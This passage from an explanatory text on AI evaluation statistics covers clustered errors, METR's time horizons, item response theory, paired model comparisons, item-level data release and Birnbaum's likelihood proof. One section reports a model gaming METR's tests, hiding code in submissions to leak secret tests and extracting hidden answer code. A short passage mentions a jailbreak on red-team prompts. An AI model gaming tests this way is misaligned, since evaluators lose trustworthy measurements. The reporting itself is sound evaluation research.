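DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but is less informative about performance on new passages, partly because it has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has only about three. Miller advises evaluators to publish the number of clusters (here, passages) beside the number of questions. Readers can then see that the effective sample is smaller than the number of questions, but they still need the clustered standard error to know how much smaller.

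### Evidence from GSM-Symbolic

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 problems from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, which made 50 parallel tests of 100 problems. Models' scores varied from one test to the next, although the problems differed only in details such as names and numbers. Because all 50 tests used the same templates, this variation reflects new versions of the same problems and excludes the extra variation that new templates would add.

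Qiu later measured that extra variation, using the original templates and harder versions of them. The experiment described earlier used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with 64 attempts per problem. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in pass rates between problems. With a correlation of 0.74 between pass rates on problems from the same template, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%.

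Qiu also checked how often nominal 95% intervals, computed in two ways, contained the score on the full pool of problems. The first method treated the 100 problems as independent. The second, a cluster bootstrap, repeatedly drew whole templates at random from the evaluated set, with replacement, and recalculated the score each time.

| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of score | Coverage, independent problems | Coverage, resampled templates |
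|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, an interval calculated without accounting for them misses the true value about half the time. These figures describe one small model, and Qiu cautions that the correlation is specific to a particular pairing of model and benchmark.

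A shared code repository has a much weaker effect than a shared template. Across 129 systems with public results on SWE-bench Verified, the median share of variance between repositories was only 0.034. But even a small correlation noticeably reduces the information in a sample when each cluster contains 20 tasks, and 40 tasks drawn from two repositories provided about as much information as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

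### How much 5,180 questions are worth

De Silva and colleagues report a far stronger effect for their maintenance questions. They calculated an average intraclass correlation of 0.896 within rules, which gives a design effect of about 40. By this calculation, the 5,180 questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

Their other results suggest a smaller loss. If two questions from the same rule had a correlation of 0.896, a model would get either all or none of the questions right for nearly every rule. The standard deviation of the pass rate across rules would be about 0.41 for a model with 75% accuracy. The average standard deviation they observed was 0.222, and only 7.3% of combinations of rule and model were entirely right or entirely wrong. The 95% intervals they calculated from the rules' pass rates were 3.2 times as wide as those that treated questions as independent.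 Squaring 3.2 gives a design effect of about 10, which leaves roughly 500 effective questions.

The most likely explanation is that 0.896 is the reliability of a rule's average over its about 44 questions, whereas the design-effect formula requires the correlation between single questions. A correlation of only 0.2 between single questions would give averages with a reliability of about 0.9. Even with 500 effective questions, nine tenths of the apparent sample is redundant for a claim about new rules. The rule-level intervals avoid the problem because they depend only on how much the pass rate varies between rules.

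### METR's task families

METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, accounts for related tasks in both its estimates and its error bars. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 fairly similar tasks. Most models make about eight attempts at each task. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

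When fitting the model, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 therefore has weight 1/4, and the whole family has weight 4, compared with 1 for a task on its own. The family's weight would be 16 if all tasks were weighted equally and 1 if all families were.

The square root is a compromise between the two positions. If tasks in a family of m have correlation ρ, the family is equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tasks. This equals √m when ρ = 1/(1 + √m), which is 0.41 for a family of two and 0.20 for a family of 16, so no single correlation justifies the rule for every family size. The rule comes close to the statistically efficient weights if correlations are moderate and somewhat weaker in larger families. The weights also affect which mixture of tasks the estimate describes, so they would matter even if the correlations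 were known exactly.

METR calculates its error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates repeating the whole evaluation. The bootstrap draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task, in the same way. It recomputes the weights, estimates the time horizon from the resampled data, and repeats the process. The spread of the estimates gives the confidence interval. Resampling families accounts for the uncertainty about which families happened to be in the suite. Also resampling tasks and attempts tends to make the interval slightly too wide, because differences between the observed families already include some chance variation from tasks and attempts.

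METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. METR regards task selection as the main source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of statistical model. When it compared several statistical models, it also tested each on task families left out of the fitting. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because near-copies of them would have remained in the data.

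### Hierarchical models

A clustered standard error corrects the uncertainty of one average. A hierarchical model describes every level of the data at once, and can answer questions about old and new templates from the same fit. HiBayES, a method and software package that Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, fits Bayesian models of this kind to evaluation results. They are the Bayesian counterpart of the mixed models that NIST tested. For attempts nested in tasks and tasks nested in templates, such a model has an extra term for the template:

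log-odds of a pass = overall level + template effect + task effect.

Each kind of effect has its own normal distribution. The analyst sets prior distributions for the overall level and the two standard deviations, then updates them using the counts.

A hierarchical model estimates each template's pass probability from both its own results and those of the other templates. If a template has a single task and the system passed it, a separate estimate would be 100%. The hierarchical estimate is closer to the average, by an amount that depends on how much the templates seem to vary. This partial pooling makes the estimates more stable when there are few results per template. The analyst uses the estimated effects for claims about the existing templates, but draws new effects from the fitted distribution for claims about new templates, which produces a wider interval.

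The assumptions matter most when there are few templates. In the worked example, with 12 templates always solved and 8 never solved, the likelihood keeps rising as the standard deviation of the template effects increases, and only the prior limits the estimate. An analyst should check whether the conclusion holds under a different prior. Fitting the model also requires knowing which tasks share a template.

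### Four flagged prompts in 328

Published results often lack the information that any of these methods would need. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. According to Kaur, the card describes a test on 328 held-out prompts. In four cases the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all.

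The count of four refers to prompts. Four of 328 is 1.2%, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the proportion of prompts on which this happens. Users receive single responses, however, and the count of prompts is not enough to calculate the proportion of responses that are harmful. If one harmful response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, which is 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses in the test. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each flagged prompt would have required only four more numbers.

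Kaur also reports that on one of the four prompts, an attempted jailbreak disrupted the model in about half of its responses. A harmful response was evidently much more likely on that prompt than on most of the others, so the 1,640 responses are not independent trials. The 328 prompts may not be independent either, since safety tests often include many variants of one attack, and the interval for prompts does not account for this.

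The same correlation weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. Suppose a system would respond harmfully to 1% of prompts of some kind, and an evaluator tries 520 of them. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful response is about 0.5%. If they are instead ten variants each of 52 attack patterns, and all variants of a pattern have the same result, the chance is 59%. Kaur recommends that developers report the unit they counted, the number of responses per prompt and an estimate of the correlation.

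### When the clusters are unknown

Template labels are easy to keep when a program generates the tasks, but prompts that people collected or wrote often lack them. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. For any given number of clusters, their method groups prompts with the most similar embeddings and assumes that all prompts in a cluster share one pass probability. It gives more weight to numbers of clusters for which that assumption better fits the observed results.

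Tests of the method used four sets of adversarial prompts and two small language models, with 25 responses sampled per prompt. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The method's average errors in predicting held-out results were also 4% to 73% lower than those of models without clusters.

On one set of prompts, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to 26% because the method gives each cluster equal weight, however many prompts it contains. The 95% interval also narrowed, from 22–40% to 24–28%. This interval describes only the average over the clusters already in the benchmark, so claims about new kinds of attack still need a clustered standard error. The method also assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success probability, a strong assumption that Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing. Prompts with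 nearly the same wording can differ greatly in difficulty, and prompts that look unrelated can fail because of the same weakness in the model.

### When there are few clusters

Clustered methods estimate how much pass rates vary between templates by comparing the templates in the evaluation, and two templates allow only one comparison. If a model always solves tasks from 60% of all templates and never solves tasks from the rest, two randomly chosen templates will have the same pass rate 52% of the time. In those cases, the clustered standard error is zero.

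Qiu found the same problem in real results. For 40 SWE-bench tasks from four repositories, nominal 95% intervals computed by resampling the repositories contained a system's score on the full benchmark 82% of the time. This fell to 53% with two repositories. With one repository it was zero, because every resample was the same repository.

Earlier evaluations can supply the missing information. Qiu estimated the correlation from ten other systems' public results and widened the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage rose to 94–95%, even with a single repository. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot study with 15 separate original problems brought coverage for the pass rate to between 93% and 98% when several problems shared a template. The correction worked less well for pass@16, where coverage was 76% with ten templates. It also assumes that the new system resembles earlier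 ones, but the correlation within repositories ranged from about 0.01 to 0.07 among the SWE-bench systems.

### Choosing the level

Clusters of tasks often belong to larger clusters. The 250 templates in GSM-Symbolic's easier and harder sets come from only 100 original problems. Qiu first split the templates between a pilot and a test set without regard to the original problems, and most of the originals in the pilot also appeared in the test set. When the templates were split by original problem instead, the result for the pass rate was almost unchanged, but the estimated correlation for pass@16 fell from 0.42 to 0.28. The new pilot had fewer original problems, which may explain part of that drop.

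The right level for clustering depends on what would change if someone repeated the evaluation to support the same claim. Qiu illustrates this with MATH-500, a set of competition problems that has subject and difficulty labels but no templates. When each simulated evaluation took all its problems from 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, scores varied widely, and the design-effect formula predicted the increase in variation fairly well. When every evaluation had the same mixture of subjects and difficulties, the usual intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. Subjects and difficulty levels should therefore count as clusters only if a new evaluation might contain a different mixture of them.

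Grouping tasks too finely leaves some correlation between the groups. The estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7 when METR excluded the publicly available tasks. The change came almost entirely from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Those tasks have separate family names in METR's data, but all involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at that. Treating them as one family would account for the correlation between them, but it would leave fewer families for estimating the variation, especially among the longest tasks, where the suite has little data.

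## Total scores, weighted scores and comparisons between models

Suppose two systems each pass 60 tasks out of 100. One passes the 60 easiest, while the other fails some of those and passes several of the hardest. Under the simplest statistical model, the two records are equally strong evidence of ability, though many people would judge the second system more able. Which tasks a system passed matters when tasks differ in more than difficulty, when the evaluator doubts that statistical model, or when the aim is to compare two systems.

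### The Rasch model

Item response theory, which test designers use for many educational exams, gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a pass are the ability minus the difficulty:

log-odds of a pass on task i = a − bᵢ.

A system passes a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7.

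Suppose the difficulties are known, and the system makes one attempt at each task. Given its ability, the outcomes are independent. Let yᵢ be 1 if the system passes task i and 0 if it fails, and write exp(x) for e to the power x. The probability of the observed outcome on task i is then exp(yᵢ(a − bᵢ))/(1 + exp(a − bᵢ)). Multiplying over all tasks gives

P(record) = [exp(as) / product of (1 + exp(a − bᵢ))] × exp(−sum of yᵢbᵢ),

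where s is the total number of passes. The part in square brackets depends on the outcomes only through s, and the last part does not involve a. By the factorization theorem, the total score is sufficient for ability.

Suppose two tasks have difficulties −1 and 1, and a system of ability a passes exactly one of them. The odds that it passed the easier one are exp(a + 1)/exp(a − 1) = exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, whatever the value of a. Given a single pass, success on the harder task is equally unlikely for weak and strong systems, so it does not help to tell them apart. Many such results would be evidence against the statistical model itself, just as an unusual order of outcomes is evidence against independent trials.

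The total is sufficient only for a fixed set of tasks. Six passes on ten tasks of difficulty 0 give an ability estimate of 0.41, while six passes on ten tasks of difficulty 2 give 2.41. A reader therefore needs to know which tasks the system attempted, though not which of them it passed. If the difficulties are unknown, the evaluator must estimate them from the results of many systems. Each system's total and the number of systems that passed each task are then jointly sufficient for the abilities and difficulties, but a leaderboard usually gives only the totals.

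### Tasks that discriminate differently

The Rasch model assumes that all tasks separate strong systems from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each task a discrimination dᵢ:

log-odds of a pass on task i = dᵢ(a − bᵢ).

If one system's ability is one unit below a task's difficulty and another's is one unit above, they pass with probabilities 0.38 and 0.62 when the task's discrimination is 0.5. When the discrimination is 2, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, so the outcome is much stronger evidence about which system made the attempt.

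With known discriminations, the same multiplication as before gives

P(record) = [exp(a × sum of dᵢyᵢ) / product of (1 + exp(dᵢ(a − bᵢ)))] × exp(−sum of dᵢbᵢyᵢ).

The outcomes and a now appear together only through the sum of dᵢyᵢ, so the sufficient statistic is a score that weights each pass by the task's discrimination.

If three tasks have discriminations 0.5, 1 and 2, a system that passes only the first two has a weighted score of 1.5, and one that passes only the third has a weighted score of 2. The second system therefore has the higher estimated ability, even though it passed fewer tasks. If all three difficulties are 0, the estimates are −0.19 and 0.19. Other difficulties would change the estimates but not their order.

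The three tasks have eight possible records, and each has a different weighted score, from 0 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5. In this example, the weighted score therefore identifies exactly which tasks the system passed. The same is true of most records when discriminations have several decimal places. The weighted score is enough to estimate ability, but an analyst needs to know which tasks the system passed to calculate it.

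The plain total gives a less precise estimate than the weighted score. On a large benchmark with equal numbers of tasks at these three discriminations, all with difficulty close to the system's ability, the estimate from the total would have about 29% more variance.

Real tasks do vary in this way. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures discrimination more simply, as the correlation across models between the score on one question and the total on all the others. It covers 66 models and 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.84 for one question but close to zero or negative for others, which means that models with higher totals did no better on those questions, or did worse. A wrong answer key can produce this pattern. The two-parameter model would give a question with a negative correlation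 a negative weight, whereas every pass raises the total.

When a benchmark measures two or more separate abilities or tendencies, no single weighted score is sufficient for all of them, whatever the weights. For example, one task set in bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark, is meant to test deduction by asking which animal a character fears. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found that the set's 1,000 questions fell into three clusters that almost exactly matched the animal in the correct answer. Scores may therefore partly reflect which animal a model tends to name.

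An evaluator may also weight tasks by importance. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) points out that a simple average over BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, gives understanding of sports the same weight as causal reasoning. A company choosing a model could instead weight tasks by how often they arise in its own work. This changes the estimand, and the best weights for the new estimand may be very different from the discriminations. Readers who want to apply their own weights need the results on each task, or at least on each type of task.

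### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon comes from a model of the same family. For a task that takes a person time t, the model assumes that

log-odds of a pass = β(log h − log t).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the log-odds of a pass are zero when t equals h. With logarithms to base 2, the log-odds fall by the slope β each time the task length doubles. Log h corresponds to ability and log t to difficulty, but the discrimination β describes the system rather than the task, and METR has to estimate it.

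For a fixed set of tasks with equal weights, the probability of a record is

exp(β × log h × s − β × L) / product of (1 + exp(β(log h − log tᵢ))),

where s is the number of passes and L is the sum of the log lengths of the tasks passed. The denominator does not depend on the outcomes. These two numbers are therefore sufficient for h and β together. If the system attempts each task several times, every pass adds one to s and that task's log length to L.

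These two invented systems each attempt ten tasks at each of five lengths:

| | 1 min | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 256 min | s | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 35 | 98 |
| System B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 35 | 120 |

Systems A and B both have a pass rate of 70%. The fitted 50% time horizon is 68 minutes for A and about 3.5 hours for B. At 80% reliability the order reverses, with horizons of about 22 minutes for A and 5 minutes for B. An evaluator with only the pass rates could not see either difference.

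If β were known, s would be sufficient without L, as in the Rasch model. With β fixed at 0.6, both systems would have a horizon of 77 minutes. This restriction has some empirical support. When METR compared several curves on task families left out of the fitting, a logistic curve with one slope for all systems made the best predictions.

METR's published estimates also weight tasks by family size, as described in the previous section. The analyst then needs the weighted number of passes and the weighted sum of log lengths, and cannot recover either from s and L. These sums are enough to compute the estimates but not their error bars, which require resampling families, tasks and attempts.

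Two sums are also not enough for an analyst who doubts the logistic curve. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and without them it could fall more steeply. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Fitting these curves generally requires the success rate at each task length.

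### Estimating a horizon from the pass rate alone

Most benchmark leaderboards publish only an overall score, which cannot determine both h and the slope β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, therefore assumes a slope of 0.6 when only the overall score is available. It then finds the value of h at which the model's predicted average score equals the observed score. For independent trials with equal weights and a known slope, this value is the maximum-likelihood estimate of h.

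METR checked the shortcut on its own suite, where it could also use the full method. Horizons estimated from overall success rates were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of 2, which was inside the error bars. METR attributed most of the gap to the weights, since the overall rate gave large families of similar tasks more influence.

This is encouraging, but the check was favourable to the shortcut because 0.6 was the average slope on the same suite. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true slope is much steeper, so the shortcut converted the high score of OpenAI's o4-mini into a much longer horizon than the detailed results supported. METR also warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the typical length of a benchmark's tasks, and encourages researchers to publish results for individual tasks.

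For multiple-choice tests, the method adds another parameter to allow for correct guesses. With this parameter, the log-odds of a pass are no longer a linear function of ability, and neither the total score nor any fixed weighted score is sufficient.

### Cheating runs in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

The choice of summary can matter far less than the definition of a pass. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

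METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first treatment is METR's standard one. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, whereas on METR's own suite, the shortcut of estimating horizons from overall success rates changed them by less than a factor of 2. Discarding the cheating runs is not neutral either, because it left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

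No statistic calculated from the final passes and fails can show which treatment of cheating runs is right, because the passes and fails depend on the treatment chosen. If an evaluator publishes a separate label for cheating runs, readers can calculate all three estimates themselves.

Ordinary grading choices can also have large effects. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts a model's final answer from its text on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Measured accuracy on the same outputs rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was an exploratory test of one model on one benchmark.

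### Two models on the same tasks

When evaluators want to know which of two models is better, the pass rates omit how many tasks both models passed, even if every task is equally difficult and equally informative. Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once, and each passes 70. The number of tasks that both passed could be anywhere from 40 to 70.

On each task, subtract B's outcome from A's. The result is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if they agree. The average of these values is the difference between the pass rates, D. Their squares are 1 on every task where the models disagree and 0 elsewhere, so their variance is the share of tasks with a disagreement minus D². For n tasks,

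standard error of the difference = √[(share of disagreements − D²)/n].

With equal pass rates, D is 0 and only the disagreements matter:

| Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.045 |
| 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.077 |

Miller divides by n − 1 instead of n, which raises the last figure to 0.078. The usual unpaired formula adds the variances of the two pass rates and gives √(0.0021 + 0.0021), or 0.065, in every row. That is correct only for an overlap of 49, the number expected if A's passes were unrelated to B's. Different models usually fail many of the same tasks, so the true overlap tends to be larger and the unpaired standard error tends to be too big.

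McNemar's test is a paired test that uses only the tasks on which two models disagree. If the models are equally good overall, each of these tasks is as likely to favour A as B, so the test compares the split with tosses of a fair coin. Suppose A passes 75 of 100 tasks and B passes 65. If they both pass 64, then A alone passes 11 and B alone passes 1. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven with a probability of about 0.006, so the result is fairly strong evidence that A is better. If they both pass only 40, the split is 35 to 25, and a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The unpaired formula puts the difference at about 1.6 standard errors in both cases.

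A reader can calculate the overlap from the two pass rates and the correlation between the models' scores, and Miller recommends publishing this correlation for each pair of models. A report on 20 models would need 190 correlations. It could instead include one table with a row for each task and a column for each model, which also lets readers account for templates.

The overlap itself sometimes matters. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital could not have learned from the overall scores that the radiologists could catch some of the system's errors.

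### Identical accuracy after compression

Developers often compress a language model, for example by storing its parameters with fewer bits, and then report that its accuracy has hardly changed. In an August 2026 audit, Singh used public results for individual questions to check what such reports leave out. The audit covers 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one benchmark or part of one.

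In 145 of the comparisons, the two accuracies were exactly the same. In 128 of those, the compressed model got some questions right that the original had got wrong, and got the same number wrong that the original had got right. Across all 145, the median share of questions that changed between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

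Across all 1,707 comparisons, the median share of changed questions was 12%, but the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. If a model samples its answers, two runs of the same model would also differ on some questions, so these changes do not by themselves prove that compression altered the model. The changes still determine how precisely an evaluation can measure the difference in accuracy.

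Claims of equivalence need this precision, because a test that finds no significant difference may simply have had too few questions. Singh recommends that evaluators choose a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and test whether the difference is smaller than that. If the true difference is zero, Singh's formula for the number of questions required is

n = 6.18 × (share of questions that change)/(margin²).

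If 12% of questions change outcome and the margin is 2 points, Singh's formula gives 1,855 questions. With that many, the test succeeds only about 60% of the time, not the 80% Singh states, because it must rule out a difference at both ends of the margin. An 80% chance requires a factor of 8.56 instead of 6.18, or about 2,570 questions. Treating the two runs as independent samples would raise Singh's figure from 1,855 to 7,722. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs fewer questions by Singh's formula (749 compared with about 2,164), because compression typically changes fewer outcomes on GPQA.

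Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with outputs for the individual questions on which the claim relied. Singh does not call any of the claims false. The 1,707 comparisons come from models that people had chosen to submit to a public leaderboard and from one vendor's own releases, so they are not a random sample of compressed models.

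### The case for publishing task-level results

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues called on researchers to release every recorded result for each system on each test example, together with information about the examples. They cited an earlier analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They also described a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. If the developers publish only the 90%, nobody else can discover this difference without running the test again.

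Results for individual tasks also expose mistakes in the evaluation. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran some published evaluations and compared the results question by question. On one benchmark, the published and repeated runs used different examples, although both followed the same recipe. On another, all of one model's published answers were blank and scored zero, but in the new run it gave real answers and scored slightly above zero. The blank answers pointed to a fault in how the model had been run, whereas the low published score alone looked like a lack of ability.

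Practice has improved unevenly since 2023. *Every Eval Ever* is also the name of a shared format and public database. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 overall results for over 22,000 models. Contributors can choose to attach a file with the prompt, output and score for every question, but Batzner and colleagues note that such data remain rare. OpenEval, the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 questions. METR publishes its analysis code and the raw data behind its time horizons.

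### Contamination, security and cost

The most common objection to publishing item-level data is contamination, because published questions and answers can end up in training data. In 2023, Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed encrypting test data and restricting access to it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, reply that secrecy gives the owners of closed data an advantage and makes contamination harder for outsiders to detect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* accepts compromises such as withholding some questions, limiting access to verified researchers, or releasing the data after a delay.

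Openness helps people detect contamination after it has happened, but it does not stop a developer from training on the questions. Publishing only a table of passes and fails largely avoids this risk. The table can identify tasks by arbitrary codes, without including questions or answers, and still support counts per task, clustered standard errors and paired tests, as long as it labels each task's template. Publishing the models' responses is riskier because a multiple-choice response marked correct reveals the answer. But with only the outcomes, outsiders cannot check the grading or find a wrong answer key.

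Security raises a similar problem. Transcripts from a test of hacking ability may contain working attacks, and a detailed description of a private task may help developers train models for it. METR releases results but keeps most of its tasks private. When it tests an openly available model through an outside provider, it requires one that does not retain the data, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Confidentiality agreements can also restrict publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy and practical constraints sometimes prevent release, but expect such cases to be exceptions.

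Cost is a weaker objection to publishing the results of a single evaluation, because the evaluator has already paid for the model's responses and only has to convert, check and upload the files. Combining results from many groups takes more sustained effort, including agreeing on a format and maintaining the collection over the long term. But if results are withheld, people who need them later have to pay to run the evaluations again. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting repeated runs or the extra expense of testing agents.

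## The likelihood principle and Birnbaum's proof

Even a complete table of passes and fails does not show how the evaluator decided how many trials to run. Two evaluators with different plans can record the same 12 outcomes in the same order. Statisticians have argued for more than sixty years about whether the plan affects what such outcomes show about the pass probability θ. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum published a short proof that it does not, based on two premises that many of his opponents accepted.

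### Nine passes and three failures

Suppose a system's trials are independent with the same pass probability θ. It passes 9 of 12, failing the last. One evaluator planned to run exactly 12 trials. Another planned to continue until the third failure, which came on the twelfth trial. We call these plans the fixed design and the third-failure design.

Under the fixed design, the three failures can fall anywhere among the 12 trials, which gives 220 orders. Under the third-failure design, the last trial must be a failure and the other two can fall anywhere among the first 11, which gives 55 orders. The probabilities of the two results are therefore

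fixed design: 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³

third-failure design: 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³.

The first expression is four times the second for every value of θ, so the two likelihood functions have the same shape. Both peak at θ = 0.75, where they are about 4.8 times as high as at θ = 0.5.

Suppose both evaluators test the hypothesis that θ is 0.5 against the alternative that it is higher. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as favourable to the alternative as the one observed. For the fixed design, such results are 9, 10, 11 or 12 passes, and the p-value is (220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or 0.073. For the third-failure design, such results have at least 9 passes before the third failure. This happens when the first 11 trials contain at most two failures, so the p-value is (55 + 11 + 1)/2,048, or 0.033. At the common threshold of 0.05, only the second evaluator has a significant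 result.

The p-values differ because they include the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur, and the two designs allow different outcomes. For example, 10 passes and 2 failures were possible only under the fixed design, and 20 passes and 3 failures only under the third-failure design.

Some estimates also depend on the plan. Under the fixed design, averaging the outcome of the first trial over all equally likely orders gives 9/12, or 0.75, the usual unbiased estimate of θ. Under the third-failure design, the last trial is always a failure, so the same averaging gives 9/11, or 0.82.

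Bayesian results can also depend on the design. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, mention reference priors, default priors that an analyst derives from the design. In this example, they give a posterior mean of 0.73 under the fixed design and 0.76 under the third-failure design. If the analyst uses the same prior for both designs, the constants 220 and 55 cancel in Bayes' theorem and the two posteriors are identical.

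### The three principles

In this literature, an experiment is a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities under each value of θ. Peña and Berger follow Birnbaum in writing Ev(E, x) for the conclusion about θ that a person draws from outcome x of experiment E. Each principle requires certain conclusions to be equal.

By the sufficiency principle, two outcomes of the same experiment should lead to the same conclusion if they share the value of a sufficient statistic. Under the fixed design, for example, nine passes should count the same in any of the 220 orders.

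The weak conditionality principle applies to a mixture, in which a fair coin decides which of two experiments to run. Under the principle, the conclusion should be the same as if the chosen experiment had been run without the coin toss.

David Cox gave the standard example in 1958, which Mayo (2014) describes in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*. An experimenter flips a coin to choose between two measuring instruments, with error variances of 1 and 1,000,000. Suppose the experimenter uses the imprecise one and gets a reading of 1,000. That is one standard deviation above zero, so the p-value for a true value of zero against a higher one is about 0.16. Averaging over both instruments lowers the p-value to about 0.08, because the precise instrument would almost never give such a reading if the true value were zero. But the precise instrument was not used, so the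 average overstates the precision of the measurement.

The same thing can happen in an AI evaluation. A coin flip decides whether a system is tested on 100 or 10,000 independent tasks. If the coin selects 10,000 and the system passes 60% of them, the standard error is 0.005. Averaging the variance over both possible sizes would give a standard error of 0.035, which is far too large for the evaluation that took place.

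Not all statisticians accept the principle in every setting. Mayo cites a textbook in which Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano write that the choice between conditional and unconditional calculations depends on the context. Someone who cares only about a procedure's average performance over many coin tosses may do better without conditioning. The principle is more persuasive for someone who wants to know what one particular result shows.

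Under the likelihood principle, two outcomes should lead to the same conclusion about θ if their likelihood functions are proportional for all values of θ. The weak version covers only outcomes of the same experiment. It amounts to the sufficiency principle, because outcomes of one experiment with proportional likelihood functions share the same value of the minimal sufficient statistic. The strong version also covers outcomes of different experiments, so only the strong version implies that 9 passes and 3 failures are the same evidence about θ under both designs. Below, "the likelihood principle" means the strong version.

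All three principles take the statistical model as given. Some textbooks treat model checks as violations of the sufficiency principle, but Mayo considers it more accurate to say that the principles do not apply while the model is in doubt. An evaluator who accepts the likelihood principle can therefore still use the order of the outcomes to test whether the trials are independent.

### The proof, step by step

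Bayesians with a fixed prior get the likelihood principle directly from Bayes' theorem, so they do not need Birnbaum's proof. Birnbaum wanted to reach frequentists, who judge methods by how often they would err in repeated use. Frequentist p-values and confidence intervals violate the likelihood principle, but many frequentists accept sufficiency and find Cox's example convincing.

The proof starts with an imagined mixture. A fair coin selects the fixed design if it lands heads and the third-failure design if it lands tails. The coin halves the probability of each result:

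heads, then 9 passes in 12 trials: 110θ⁹(1 − θ)³

tails, then the third failure on trial 12: 27.5θ⁹(1 − θ)³.

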